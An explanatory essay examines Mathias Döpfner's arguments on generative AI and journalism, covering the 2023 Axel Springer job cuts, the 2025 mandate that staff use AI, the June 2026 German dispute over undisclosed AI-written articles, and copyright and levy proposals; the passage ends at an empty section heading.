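# Mathias Döpfner on generative AI and the future of journalism

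## The February 2023 letter and the claim that original reporting will survive

Mathias Döpfner, born in Bonn in 1963, is a German journalist who runs and co-owns the publishing group Axel Springer. He took a doctorate in musicology, worked as a music critic and edited two newspapers before joining Axel Springer in 1998 as editor-in-chief of its daily Welt. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Mathias Döpfner*, he became chief executive in 2002.

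In Germany the group publishes Welt and the tabloid Bild. Abroad it owns Politico, Business Insider, the newsletter publisher Morning Brew and, since June 2026, Britain's Telegraph titles, according to Press Gazette. Döpfner and Friede Springer, the founder's widow, together hold 95% of the shares, dpa-AFX (2025) reported when the company split up in April 2025. Before the split, the American investment firm KKR had a large stake, and the group ran classified-advertising businesses such as the job site Stepstone.

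Since February 2023, Döpfner has argued that generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, will take over much routine journalism, while original reporting will keep its value. He has also told his staff that they must use AI, and demanded that AI companies pay for news. When he first made the argument, OpenAI's ChatGPT had been open to the public for three months and could already produce essays and news articles in seconds. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue and answer text.

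### What Döpfner wrote

Döpfner first made the argument in a letter to employees on 28 February 2023 about the future of Bild and Welt. He wrote that AI could make independent journalism "better than it ever was" or "simply replace it", according to *Germany's biggest publisher warns AI could 'replace' journalism* (2023) by AFP, whose reporters saw the letter.

Döpfner argued roughly that tools like ChatGPT promised a "revolution" in information, and that computers would soon be better than journalists at the "aggregation of information", meaning collecting, summarising and rewriting what others have already published. To survive, he reasoned, a publisher had to offer things a machine could not assemble from existing text, namely exclusive news, investigations and original commentary. Journalists would also still have to work out people's "true motives". Cooban (2023), in *The owner of Insider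 and Politico tells journalists*, quoted his conclusion from the memo: "Only those who create the best original content will survive."

Döpfner said that personality-driven features and entertainment coverage, as well as investigative reporting, were becoming "increasingly important", so his "original content" includes celebrity interviews as well as corruption stories. Original reporting in the narrower sense, finding and publishing facts that were not public before, is only part of what he expected to last.

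On the same day, the company published a summary of the plan on its website. The summary quoted Döpfner, who made a different distinction, between journalistic creation, which was "becoming the core of what we do", and journalistic production, which was becoming an increasingly automated by-product (Axel Springer, 2023). The two distinctions can classify the same person differently. An editor who spends the day rewriting agency copy belongs to creation, because the job consists of writing articles, but under the earlier distinction that editor is an aggregator, doing work that Döpfner expected machines to do better.

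Döpfner wrote that there would be "significant job reductions" in production, layout, proofreading and administration, according to DW's *Axel Springer to cut jobs, warns AI could replace journalism* (2023). He gave no figure for the cuts and offered a voluntary severance scheme. He promised to spare, and even invest in, what he called the journalistic core of reporters, authors and specialist editors. But he said this was not a job guarantee, and that the company would part with editorial staff who no longer had the skills it needed.

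### What the headlines made of it

Much of the coverage conflated the forecast about aggregation with the announcement of job cuts. CNN headlined Cooban's story "AI is coming for your jobs", although Cooban reported further down that reporters and specialist editors were not currently a target. Daniel (2023), in *The CEO of one of the world's biggest media companies just said*, wrote of AI making some journalists obsolete as Döpfner "plans staff cuts", then explained that editorial staff were not yet part of those cuts. A week later, Ahmed (2023), in *Axel Springer, owner of Politico, plans to shutter print operations*, repeated a trade report that AI products would replace some of the company's journalists. Döpfner had raised that as a possibility for the profession but had not announced it as a plan for his own newsrooms.

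The threat in the headlines came from Döpfner himself, who wrote the words "simply replace it" in his internal letter. The company's public summary left them out, so readers of the website learned only that automation and AI would make journalism "even more crucial than before". MediaPost's *Axel Springer CEO Eyes Digital-Only, Warns AI Could Replace Journalism* was one of the few reports to distinguish the website text from the letter.

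The slogan in both was "digital only", which meant that Axel Springer would eventually stop printing newspapers. EUWID's *Axel Springer to stop printing newspapers* traces this goal to an interview Döpfner gave the German news agency dpa on 23 January 2023, before the letter. The phrase "AI first", which would fit his later positions well, appears neither in the company's summary nor in the passages of the letter that the press quoted. The company's language moved towards AI in stages. In a September 2024 press release about the coming split, KKR (2024) and Axel Springer said the publisher's most important task was to shape the future of independent, AI-supported journalism. By June 2025 Döpfner was telling his executives that "AI is the new digital", as quoted in MediaPost's *Axel Springer Tells Staff They Only Have To Explain If They Did*.

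### The cuts at Bild in June 2023

In early June 2023, Döpfner told staff in an internal podcast that he was setting up a team to invest in and buy AI companies, looking for technology that might disrupt Axel Springer's own business. If somebody wanted to kill journalism, he said, "let us journalists do it ourselves". The Decoder's *Axel Springer announces first AI-related layoffs* (2023) covered the podcast and excerpts from an email to staff, which Der Spiegel journalist Anton Rainer published on Twitter about a week later.

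The email was far more direct about AI and jobs than the February letter. Management announced an "AI offensive" and said it would part with colleagues who were "replaced by AI and/or processes in the digital world", as well as with people whose skills did not suit the new set-up. For example, the duty editor who oversees production of the printed paper would become obsolete, and AI would "very soon" be able to do the print layout entirely. Prakash (2023), in *German media mogul's leading tabloid is sacking 20% of the newsroom*, put the cuts at around 200 of Bild's 1,000 jobs, a figure from CNN, and reported that editors' and proofreaders' roles would "no longer exist as they do today". These cuts went beyond the production and administrative jobs in the February letter, though how far depends on what kind of editor management meant.

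A Bild spokesperson then told CNN that the job cuts had nothing to do with AI, which would only save editors and reporters time. This is hard to reconcile with the mail, partly because the phrase "AI and/or processes in the digital world" covers both a chatbot that writes headlines and an ordinary content-management system that makes a page designer unnecessary. Nobody outside the company can tell from it how many of the 200 jobs were cut because of AI and how many because of other digital processes.

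Axel Springer had been reviewing the structure of its German media business since autumn 2022, according to W&V's *Axel Springer kündigt Stellenabbau bei "Bild" und "Welt" an*. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, so the review can hardly have begun as a response to it. As part of the same project, Döpfner wanted the German media business to improve its result by about €100 million within three years, through higher revenue as well as lower costs. Management had also decided to run Bild and Welt as separate units with much smaller central departments, which would have eliminated administrative jobs in any case.

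The planned exit from print accounts for most of the other jobs on the list, because layout staff and the duty editor of a printed paper are needed only while the paper is printed. AI brought the date of these cuts forward, or management expected it to, since in June 2023 automatic layout was still expected "very soon". On this evidence, restructuring and the retreat from print caused the cuts, and AI gave the company a reason to think it could make them sooner and deeper. Citing AI also helped management, because it made a savings programme look like an adjustment to technology that no publisher could avoid.

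The trade union Verdi attacked the programme on this point. Christoph Schmitz, a member of its national executive, said that Axel Springer was cutting "without economic necessity" and because of exaggerated profit expectations. The group had beaten its targets for 2022, with revenue of about €3.9 billion and a profit of roughly €750 million, more than 95% of it from digital business. But those figures covered the whole group, including Stepstone and the other classified platforms. They show that Axel Springer could have afforded to keep the staff, but give little indication of whether Bild and Welt could have paid for them out of their own earnings.

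### From "creation" to "creators"

Döpfner has since kept to his argument about original content, but the business plan around it has changed. In February 2023 Claudius Senst, who ran the Bild group, wanted more than 20 million digital visits a day by 2026 and planned to earn money from them mainly through advertising. In June 2025 Döpfner told about 100 executives in Berlin that "the business model of maximizing clicks and advertising is over", according to MediaPost's *Axel Springer Hopes To Build A New AI-Driven Business*. He wanted long-term relationships with readers who come to the company's titles directly. That aim makes sense if AI summaries above search results keep people from clicking through.

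At the same meeting he called for a third business, besides journalism and marketing media, that would grow fast, earn high margins and serve as "a strategic hedge". His wish for a hedge suggests he may not have been certain that the best original content would survive and make money.

His largest bet since then has nevertheless been on a newspaper, the Telegraph. In *Springer-Chef Döpfner* (Knauth, 2026), a dpa interview from September 2026, he called the paper highly profitable, with almost a million digital subscribers, and said that Axel Springer had decided within a few hours to make a binding offer. He plans to expand it into other English-speaking markets, starting with countries such as Australia, the United States and India.

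The introduction to the interview summarizes Döpfner's view that journalists should work as "creators" instead of "educators of the people". The word recalls "creation" in his 2023 letter, but there he contrasted people who create with machines that aggregate and software that lays out pages, while in 2026 he contrasted them with colleagues who preach. According to a dpa report from the same conversation, carried in *Springer-Chef Döpfner über Medien* (Knauth, 2026), he said journalists should be driven by curiosity and first find out the facts. They could then comment as provocatively as they liked, "but not educate". He linked this to lost trust and said parts of journalism had moved too far from their readers and viewers.

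Both versions put finding things out first, and they are also linked commercially, since readers who distrust a newspaper will not pay for it, however exclusive its stories are. Critics find the emphasis on reporting hard to reconcile with some of Döpfner's choices. *Mathias Döpfner* (Rusbridger, 2026), a long and hostile profile by a former editor of the Guardian, describes how Axel Springer gave its annual award to the investor Peter Thiel, who helped put the news site Gawker out of business. More than 120 employees protested beforehand.

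### Testing the claim

Döpfner predicts that machines will be better than people at aggregation. He also predicts what readers and advertisers will pay for, which needs different evidence.

Whether Döpfner was right about the machines depends largely on what "better" means. Routine news was already partly automated before ChatGPT. Daniel pointed out in 2023 that the Bloomberg and Reuters newswires had long used software to find and publish the figures in company reports. Language models can also write whole paragraphs, faster and more cheaply than any newsroom, so Döpfner was plainly right on speed and price. His claim is harder to support on accuracy. By the time of his letter, the technology site CNET had already published AI-written articles, some of them riddled with errors. Models have improved enormously since, so that episode is poor evidence about today's systems. But Schuler (2026)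 reports in *Journalismus in den USA* that A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of the New York Times, still criticises media companies that let AI write and publish articles on its own responsibility, partly because of the mistakes that resulted.

Sulzberger's own example of good AI use complicates Döpfner's distinction. A Times reporter covering the war in Gaza used AI to search millions of images for bomb craters. The software greatly reduced the number of images, and the reporter then checked each remaining one and judged whether the findings would hold. This was original reporting, since it uncovered facts that nobody had published, yet a machine did much of the searching. So the work that Döpfner called irreplaceable includes steps a machine can do. The reporter still had to check the results and take responsibility for any errors. A claim that only these tasks are irreplaceable would be narrower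 than Döpfner's and probably easier to defend.

The half about money rests on the sentence "Only those who create the best original content will survive", which makes original work necessary for survival but does not say it is enough. A story that no machine could produce may still fail to earn back what it cost, particularly if an AI service can summarise it for its own users minutes after publication. Sulzberger fears just such a business model, one that first exploits journalism and then makes it superfluous. Döpfner would not disagree, and he responds to the problem by demanding that AI companies pay for news. But in doing so he also concedes that being irreplaceable is not enough to keep a newsroom going.

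Another objection comes from inside the newsroom, where young reporters learn the trade by rewriting agency reports, ringing the police press office and sitting through council meetings. Some of them later become the investigators whom Döpfner wants to keep. Routine articles also bring in money. Senst's 20 million daily visits to Bild could never have come from exclusives alone, and advertising around ordinary news has long helped to pay for more expensive reporting. If machines take over the ordinary news, a publisher has to train reporters in some other way and find the money elsewhere. One reply, in the staff mail of June 2023, was that AI would give journalists "more time for research and creativity". That can happen only if management leaves the saved hours with the reporters, and it announced job cuts in the same mail.

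Maria Exner, who directs Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, doubts that cheaper production helps at all. She argues in Publix's *Why AI Will Not Solve the Media Crisis* (2026) that the media suffer from a lack of trust, attention and orientation, and that AI makes things worse by adding more content when there is already plenty. Her objection is strong against Döpfner's position in 2023, when he wanted leaner production and more visits to Bild, but weaker against his position in 2025, when he had given up on maximising clicks.

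Döpfner has not answered the objection that few people will ever pay for some kinds of reporting. Kramp (2026), in a policy paper that draws on a survey of more than 1,000 German journalists, argues that some journalism is worth more to democracy than it can earn on the market, and that it needs stable public-value funding that preserves its independence. Döpfner's test of survival is purely commercial. The Telegraph, with its subscribers and profits, passes easily, but a reporter who covers a district court in a town with few subscribers may well fail, even though no language model could have written that original work.

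## Whether journalists must use AI and say when they do

Döpfner had earlier predicted what AI would do to journalism, and by the summer of 2025 he was telling his own staff to use it. On 16 July he spoke from Berlin to Axel Springer's employees worldwide, at the first such meeting since the company's split. Darcy (2025), in *Axel Springer's A.I. Edict*, described a 50-minute recording in which Döpfner wore a T-shirt reading "We're All Creators Again" and called the current change in technology the biggest "in modern civilization".

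### The rules of July 2025

Döpfner said nobody at the company had to explain why they had used AI to prepare a presentation or analyse a document. "You only have to explain if you didn't use AI." According to TheWrap's *CEO of Europe’s Largest Publisher Mandates AI Use in Newsrooms*, he expected every department to use AI but gave no specific guidelines. He named no penalty in the reported remarks, and both of his examples were office work.

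Döpfner suggested that AI could help with some editorial tasks. He told staff they could use it as much as they wanted, provided they took responsibility to "double- and triple-check that it's true". An error made with AI counted the same as an error made without it. He thought some errors were inevitable while the company learned to use the technology, and that it would have to apologise for them.

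"We would never say this article was made with the help of AI," Döpfner said. He compared using AI to doing a Google search, which no newspaper discloses either.

Döpfner also said he relied on ChatGPT in his own work, from analysis to writing op-eds. After the Sun Valley conference, an annual gathering of media and technology executives in Idaho, he recorded a voice memo about his meetings and had ChatGPT turn it into a summary for his managers. He called the summary "the most perfect document I've ever sent".

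The Google comparison fits only some uses of AI. A reporter who asks ChatGPT for the date of a court ruling and then checks it against the ruling is using it roughly as she would a search engine. But a traditional search engine finds text that other people wrote, and the reporter still writes her own. When ChatGPT drafts an op-ed, it does the job of a ghostwriter, and whether to name a ghostwriter is a much older and less settled question.

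The instruction to check everything works only if journalists follow it, and an experienced journalist at the European publisher Mediahuis did not. Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, its "Journalism and Society fellow", after he used AI without checking its output. Columbia Journalism Review reports that 15 of the 53 posts in his newsletter contained quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated. He had attributed some of them to eight commentators, academics and journalists, one of whom wrote the magazine's account. A single case doesn't show how often journalists fail to check, but Vandermeersch knew the trade as well as anyone at Axel Springer does.

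Döpfner's rules make that kind of lapse more likely because employees have to justify not using AI, but nobody has to show that the checking was done. Someone short of time will therefore skimp on the checking. The employee who used the tool then takes the blame for the error, even though the company benefits from the faster work.

### The deleted articles of June 2026

Eleven months later, a dispute broke out in Germany over the use of AI for much more than research. It began when the transparency group FragDenStaat ran speeches and articles by Mario Voigt, the Christian Democratic premier of the eastern state of Thuringia, through detection software. The group concluded that AI had apparently generated most of the text in many of them, including a speech for the victims of Nazism. Gärtner (2026), in *Unendlich leer*, reports that the group put Voigt's use of AI at ten times the usual level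 in politics.

One of the texts was a guest article for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a leading German newspaper. *»FAZ« löscht Gastbeitrag von Mario Voigt wegen KI-Verdacht* (von Eisenhart Rothe, 2026), published by Zeit on 10 June, reports that the FAZ asked Voigt's office whether AI had written the article. The office replied in general terms that AI was part of everyday work in modern organisations in 2026, and the FAZ withdrew the article. A detection tool had estimated that the text was 100 percent AI, according to a summary above the Zeit report. Zeit produced that summary with AI and labelled it as such, with a warning about possible errors.

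Detection software infers authorship from style and can be wrong, but FragDenStaat's other finding did not depend on it. An article the FAZ published under Voigt's name in August 2025, apparently the same one, quoted three scholars. FragDenStaat could not verify any of the quotations in the scholars' books or online writings. Language models are known for inventing such quotations, though people invent them too.

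On Friday 12 June, Döpfner defended Voigt in Welt, his own company's newspaper. He had prompted an AI to write a polemic against the FAZ, and he published the result under his own name. The text called the deletion a "desperate attempt from the stagecoach-lobby to ban the automobile" (translated in DW's *AI scandal rocks the German media*, 2026) and accused the FAZ of a "post-moral campaign". Fromm (2026), in *KI im Journalismus*, notes that Döpfner described the text as 100 percent AI-written and that the AI came from Google, a company he used to fight.

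Döpfner disclosed the machine's part on the day of publication. Deutschlandfunk's *Döpfner verteidigt KI-Gebrauch in politischen Texten* (2026) had reported his intervention by 11:47 that morning, and at 16:53 taz's *Nicht kenntlich gemacht* (2026) reported that he had marked the commentary as AI-generated. It is less certain that the label was there from the start. A year earlier, he had told his staff that the company would never print such a notice. The exception makes sense, since the joke depended on readers knowing that a machine had written the attack. But this means the Welt article is little evidence of how readers would react to the practice he recommended, which is to use AI without mentioning it.

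The same afternoon, the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel announced that its former editor-in-chief and publisher, Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, would not write for it until further notice. Casdorff, who was still contributing as editor-at-large, had repeatedly used AI to compose opinion pieces without saying so. The newspaper took several of the pieces offline while it examined them. "I used AI in the texts," Casdorff said in an apology that DW quoted. "I should have made that clear."

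The dispute then reached the federal government when Die Zeit found that Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, had apparently also had speeches and articles written by AI. The business daily Handelsblatt reacted first, and by 15 June the FAZ's Sunday edition had taken his guest article offline (Kammer 2026, *FAS nimmt Gastbeitrag von Digitalminister offline*). His ministry saw nothing wrong and described AI as a supporting tool.

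### The case for a human author

Tagesspiegel's editors called AI a tool that simplifies and improves some steps of editorial work. Under their guidelines, however, authors must do the judging, the weighing of information, the analysis and the writing themselves. Casdorff had broken a binding rule that the editors said everyone at the paper knew.

This rule differs from Döpfner's by including the writing. Döpfner chose the target and tone of his polemic, so much of the judgement was his. But if the text was entirely AI-written, as he said, the arguments and the stagecoach comparison came from the machine. People who try to write a commentary unaided often find halfway through that their argument does not hold, or that they believe something slightly different from what they set out to say. They may never notice this if they only read and approve a fluent draft. This is the best reason to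 count the writing as part of the judgement, and checking facts two or three times does not solve the problem.

Vera Katzenberger, a media researcher at Leipzig University, told DW that the Casdorff case was especially serious because it concerned "the core of journalistic work", not brainstorming or research. People buy newspapers partly for the expertise or outlook of particular writers. She argued that the public could well see an undisclosed AI-generated opinion piece as deception. A subscriber who pays to read what Casdorff thinks about the government, but gets text generated by a language model, has not received what he paid for, even if every sentence is true.

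She also argued, on political grounds, that generating commentaries with AI interferes directly with how public opinion forms, because commentaries help citizens form their own opinions and AI has no values, political position or sense of responsibility. This argument is weaker where a named person has read the text and stands by it, because someone with values and a position is then responsible for it. It is stronger if many commentators rely on the same few models, since their columns may start to resemble one another while the different bylines suggest a range of independent views.

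Katzenberger's claim about deception is about what readers expect, but she presented it as a possibility and gave no survey figures. The editors who removed articles within days evidently believed that readers would mind. Niewendick (2026) warned in *KI und die neuen Grenzen im Journalismus* that secretly AI-written texts put trust in journalism at risk. But editors and columnists have a professional interest in human authorship, so their reaction is poor evidence of what the public wants.

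The argument about paying for a particular mind raises another problem for Döpfner, who in his letter of February 2023 counted original commentary among the things that would keep publishers in business. If Google's software can write a commentary fit for Welt, then either commentary is less safe from AI than he thought, or its originality lies in the idea and the author's name and hardly at all in the prose.

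### What can be said for Döpfner

Grimberg (2026) mocks the whole affair in *KI-Artikel von Mathias Döpfner*, but points out that many published texts should carry the notice "may contain contributions from aides or press officers". Few readers imagine that a premier writes his own speeches. If Voigt's staff may draft an article for him without anyone mentioning it, it is not obvious why a machine may not. This helps Döpfner against the FAZ, but much less against Tagesspiegel, because a newspaper employs a columnist to do his own writing. Döpfner chose the easier of the two cases, though Casdorff's did not become public until a few hours after Döpfner's article appeared.

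Döpfner told his staff that truthfulness mattered most and that AI errors counted like any others. By that standard, untraceable quotations attributed to three scholars are reason enough to correct or withdraw an article, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In his polemic, Döpfner treated the deletion as hostility to technology, but his own rules could have led to the same result.

The left-wing weekly Jungle World, not a natural ally of Döpfner, published a more general defence of his position. In *Der Geist in der Maschine*, Viol (2026) argues that human authorship guarantees neither quality nor truth. His example is a report by the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk about a shop selling Islamic "modest fashion". The shop's owner compares women to mobile phones that need a protective case, and the reporters did not comment on this. Viol notes that ChatGPT did criticise the omission.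 He thinks that calls for "real" journalism by real people shift attention from whether a text is true to who is speaking. He nevertheless accepts that journalists undermine their own profession when they leave the checking and weighing of facts to machines. His argument is effective against anyone who thinks a human name guarantees quality, but it does not answer Katzenberger's complaint that the reader was misled about whose opinion it was.

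If most articles involve some AI, a notice under all of them would also tell readers almost nothing. In BDZV and Retresco's *KI-Reifegrad-Report 2025* (2025), a survey by the German newspaper publishers' association and a company that sells AI software, 96 percent of the media houses said they used AI in the newsroom. Retresco has an interest in a high number, and a publisher that uses AI somewhere may have many journalists who do not. Katzenberger herself says that AI has become as natural as a spell-checker for many journalists, and that it is becoming harder to tell support from authorship. She wants newsrooms to decide which uses to allow, when to require labels, and how much a writer must contribute personally.

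### The Press Council's position

The German Press Council, the self-regulatory body for the country's print and online media, partly supports each side. It considers a labelling requirement for AI-generated texts unnecessary. When it judges a complaint, it disregards who created the article and with what tools. Döpfner told his staff something very similar about errors.

The Council also holds newsrooms fully responsible for everything they publish, including machine-generated text. Döpfner placed the duty to check on the individual user, but under the Council's rule a publisher cannot excuse a false report by blaming the employee who failed to check it, let alone the software.

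In March 2026 the Council publicly censured Axel Springer's Business Insider over an AI-generated report about a mother working from home with a toddler, which the website had attributed to a named author and later deleted. The censure can probably be reconciled with the view that it does not matter who wrote a text. Leaving out a label does not imply anything about how an article was produced, whereas putting a person's name above a report of everyday life implies that this person found something out. If nobody did, the byline is false, and the Council regards serious breaches of truthfulness and due diligence as violations whatever tool was used. DW describes the ruling only briefly, so it is hard to say whether the same reasoning would extend to an opinion column like Casdorff's.

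### What a byline promises

Döpfner and his critics agree that journalists may use AI and that someone must take responsibility for the result. They disagree about what a byline means. Döpfner takes it to mean that the named person stands behind the text and will take the blame if it is wrong. Tagesspiegel and Katzenberger think it also means that this person thought the matter through and wrote the text.

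Döpfner's view is fairly strong for news reporting. A reader who wants to know whether a company has cut 200 jobs needs the number to be right and somebody to complain to if it is wrong. Responsibility is also easier to enforce than authorship, because an editor can look up a quotation but has to trust the author or a detection program to establish who wrote a paragraph. Still, not all newsrooms think responsibility is enough. The June 2026 rules of the German news agency dpa (2026) require a final human review and also forbid reporting generated solely by AI. An article produced the way Döpfner produced his polemic would break the second rule, even if an editor had checked it carefully.

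Döpfner's view is much weaker for commentary, because most of what readers get from it is the writer's own judgement. Yet he says he uses ChatGPT for his own op-eds. A notice like the one he printed in Welt would take almost no effort and would answer most of Katzenberger's objection, since her charge of deception applies only to undisclosed use. It would not meet Tagesspiegel's rule, which requires authors to do the writing themselves even if they disclose using AI.

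## Platform power and the case for a new copyright law

Döpfner's quarrel with Google, whose AI wrote his June 2026 polemic, goes back more than a decade. On 17 April 2014 he published an open letter in the FAZ to Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman. Döpfner noted in *Letter from Mathias Döpfner, CEO of Axel Springer* that Schmidt had repeatedly mentioned Axel Springer in an earlier FAZ piece replying to an article headed "Fear of Google". The FAZ introduced the letter as a German manager's confession of his company's "total dependence on Google", according to the copy in Gurstein's *CEO of Axel Springer* (2014).

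"We are afraid of Google," Döpfner wrote, and added that hardly any of his colleagues dared to say so publicly. He also accused the company of trying to build a "digital superstate" free of antitrust and privacy rules, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Leading German Publisher Says Google Is Building Digital Superstate*. Columbia Journalism Review considered that this fight made him a kind of international spokesman for resistance to big technology companies.

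### The argument of April 2024

Ten years later Döpfner wrote a second guest article for the FAZ, which heise online's *Axel Springer CEO* summarises. He began by pointing out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of 300 billion dollars in 2023, three quarters of it from advertising. He argued that Google had largely taken over the business model of publishers and the wider creative industries, and that three EU competition fines totalling 8 billion euros had changed nothing. In his view, digital journalism had become unattractive as a business, with a few exceptions.

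In 2019 an EU directive created the press publishers' right, which lets publishers ask online services to pay for using their articles. Döpfner said the publishers' long fight for digital copyright had succeeded, but too late. He argued that large language models had since made the old concept of copyright obsolete, and that Google was ideally placed again, this time in a duopoly with OpenAI and Microsoft. He wrote that "you no longer need to be afraid of Google" because it had already won.

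Döpfner blamed timing, but bargaining power probably matters at least as much. The right lets a publisher ask Google for money, but it doesn't make Google need that publisher's articles. If Welt rejects a low offer and withdraws its articles, it loses readers, while Google loses one source among thousands. Publishers would have to refuse together to change this, but each would gain by accepting an offer while the others held out.

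He also warned that AI threatened democracy and could "undermine and destroy every party, every politician, every election". Fake news had already become a fixed part of election campaigns, he said, and the American organisation Freedom House had downgraded more and more countries for seventeen years in a row. He argued that politicians had been slow to act when the dispute was mainly about the market economy, but would fight to keep their own power. Either the AI platforms would regulate themselves and pay properly for intellectual work, or politicians would set limits "more quickly and more resolutely" and protect intellectual property in the same way as real property.

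The weakest part of Döpfner's argument is the step from protecting elections to changing copyright law. Faked campaign videos and payment for publishers are separate problems, and a law that solved one would leave the other unsolved. To connect them, he needs the further premise that democracies cannot defend themselves without a solvent press. He plainly believes this, since he wrote that authors, journalists and media would not be the only things to disappear.

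Döpfner's comparison with real property also implies more protection than he can want. A landowner can keep everyone out, but copyright protects the wording of an article and lets anyone use the facts in it. If facts belonged to whoever published them first, Bild would need permission to report what Der Spiegel had uncovered.

At a news industry congress in London on 24 April 2024, Döpfner said that generative AI had initially undone about two decades of work on copyright. The remedy could be a new copyright law or a different legal instrument, according to *Axel Springer CEO on OpenAI deal* (2024). He thought securing such a framework mattered more than short-term money.

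### The suit over advertising

Axel Springer has also used existing law to pursue lost advertising revenue. Reuters' *Google hit with $2.3 billion lawsuit by Axel Springer, other media groups* (2024) reports that on 28 February 2024 it and 31 other media groups, including Norway's Schibsted, sued Google for about 2.1 billion euros. They filed in Amsterdam, a popular venue for antitrust damages claims. Fortune (2024) called the suit another front in a long war, because Axel Springer had previously fought Google mainly over fees for text snippets in search results.

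The suit concerns "ad tech", the software that sells advertising space on websites. The publishers say Google's conduct made this market less competitive and cost them income. The European Publishers Council (EPC) pointed out that the French competition authority found in 2021 that Google had harmed website publishers by favouring its own tools. The European Commission raised formal objections to the same conduct in 2023.

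These findings support Döpfner's claim that Google used its power unfairly, but they account for only part of the advertising money that moved to Google. Many advertisers switched because an advertisement beside a search for running shoes reaches people who want running shoes, and no court will compensate a newspaper for losing those advertisers. The suit also rests on ordinary competition law, so it does little to show that Europe needs new copyright rules.

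### Traffic after the AI summaries

The case for new rules depends more on Google answering readers' questions itself. In July 2025 Döpfner told his staff that traffic to Axel Springer's sites had dropped significantly after Google began placing AI summaries above its search links. He called this "a little hint" of what was coming. TheWrap, which reported the remark, gave no figure and wrote of "direct traffic". That term normally means visits by people who go straight to a site, which search summaries should hardly affect, so Döpfner presumably meant visits from Google.

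IO+'s *Media vs Big Tech* (2026) cites a 43 percent decline in web traffic to news sites, but this figure is a prediction. In October 2026, five French publishing and online associations complained to the European Commission about Google's AI Overviews (summaries) and AI Mode (conversational search). Their public statement does not estimate lost traffic, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). France could supply better evidence, because Google launched the features there only on 22 July 2026. Comparing traffic to French news sites before and after that date, and with traffic to sites in countries that already had the summaries, would help separate Google's effect from a general decline in reading news.

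Even without a reliable number, the way AI summaries can replace visits to news sites is a problem for Döpfner's faith in exclusives. If Welt spends three months establishing that a minister hid a contract, rival newspapers can repeat the story within the hour, as they always could. Readers who wanted the details used to have to open someone's article. Now an AI summary can satisfy them on Google's page, and Welt earns nothing from them if they don't visit its site.

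How much this hurts a publisher depends on how it makes money. A newspaper that relies on advertising loses income with every lost visit, while one with loyal subscribers loses less because they have already paid and mostly come to it directly. But newspapers also need new subscribers, many of whom used to discover them through search results. Exclusive reporting can therefore still pay, but mainly for newspapers that people already know and seek out.

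### What the existing law allows

AI companies can reply that European law already gives publishers a choice. The 2019 copyright directive has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, which lets companies copy publicly accessible works for this purpose unless the owner objects. A publisher that does not want its articles used for training can object in a machine-readable form.

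In practice the objection is hard to make effective. In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, Creative Commons complains that there is no agreed standard for opting out and developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Creative Commons promotes free sharing and has no stake in stronger property rights for newspapers, which makes its complaint more credible. It wants a common standard and an EU register of opt-outs, but neither would remove articles from models that companies have already trained.

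A pending case before the EU's highest court may settle how far the press publishers' right reaches. In it, the Hungarian publisher Like Company objects to the use of its articles by Google's chatbot Gemini. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) considered that training falls outside this right because it is not an "online use" of a press publication. He also thought that applying the text and data mining exception to training would not unreasonably prejudice rightholders.

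He took a different view of retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up current articles and writes its answer from them. He concluded that this does count as an online use, and he did not consider it manifestly free in Like Company's case. The court need not follow him, but if it does, a right from 2019 would cover much of what Döpfner complained about in 2025. Döpfner's claim that language models had made the old copyright obsolete would then hold for training but much less for answers about the news. Publishers would still have to get Google to pay, with as little bargaining power as before.

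### Drexl's alternative

Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, agrees with Döpfner that copyright falls short, but for a different reason. He cites the case that the German music rights society GEMA won against OpenAI in November 2025, in which a Munich court ruled that storing song lyrics so that users could retrieve them infringed copyright. The Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI* reports that Drexl thinks such wins obscure the real problem. Models reproduce stored works in relatively few cases, and their developers try to prevent it.

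Copyright protects a work against imitation but permits substitution, in which something new does the same job. An AI article can therefore drive journalists out of the market without taking a single sentence from existing texts. This applies to the Welt example, because a summary in new words draws readers away from the original article without copying its wording.

Drexl's preferred remedy is a levy on commercial providers and operators of generative AI. Collecting societies, which already gather royalties for authors, would pay it out as a supplement based on what each author had received from them over the previous five years. Nobody would have to prove that a model had used a particular work. Authors whose work AI companies never used would also receive money, since they too compete with AI output.

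For journalism, he also proposes a citizen's levy similar to the German broadcasting fee. Voters would decide each year which press publishers receive the money. To qualify, publishers would have to meet quality standards and devote a minimum share of their spending to paying journalists.

Döpfner has little reason to welcome either part. The AI levy would go to authors, who could not transfer their claim, so it would bypass Axel Springer. The citizen's levy would discourage publishers from replacing journalists with AI, which Bild's management said in 2023 that it would do. More fundamentally, an owner of real property can refuse to sell, whereas a levy lets AI companies carry on as long as they pay. The levy fits the economic problem better, because a right to refuse copying does not stop AI output from replacing journalists' work. Its weakness is that payments based on past royalties reflect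 past success, so a young reporter with a major scoop might get very little.

The German government has moved in Drexl's direction. In November 2026 it proposed that AI providers pay when their systems generate content in the EU, even if no protected work is recognisable in it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*). Only rightholders who release their works for training free of charge would share in the money. Others could object and negotiate their own licences. A publisher of Axel Springer's size would probably negotiate, but a local newspaper can rarely do so successfully.

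### Whose interest a stronger right serves

Döpfner's critics can therefore object that a stronger property right would mostly benefit companies like his, which had already sold OpenAI a licence. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) observes that existing licensing deals are between the largest AI developers and the largest rightholders. The group favours collective payment instead.

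This is a good objection to Döpfner's remedy, but it does not refute his diagnosis. Five large German media organisations made similar demands in an open letter in 2026. They included the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, which are funded mainly by the broadcasting fee and lose far less when fewer people visit their sites. Some supporters of the alternatives also have a financial interest. Cornelißen notes that the collecting societies, which argued early for payment on AI output, would administer the money and deduct their costs from it.

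### Did politicians act faster?

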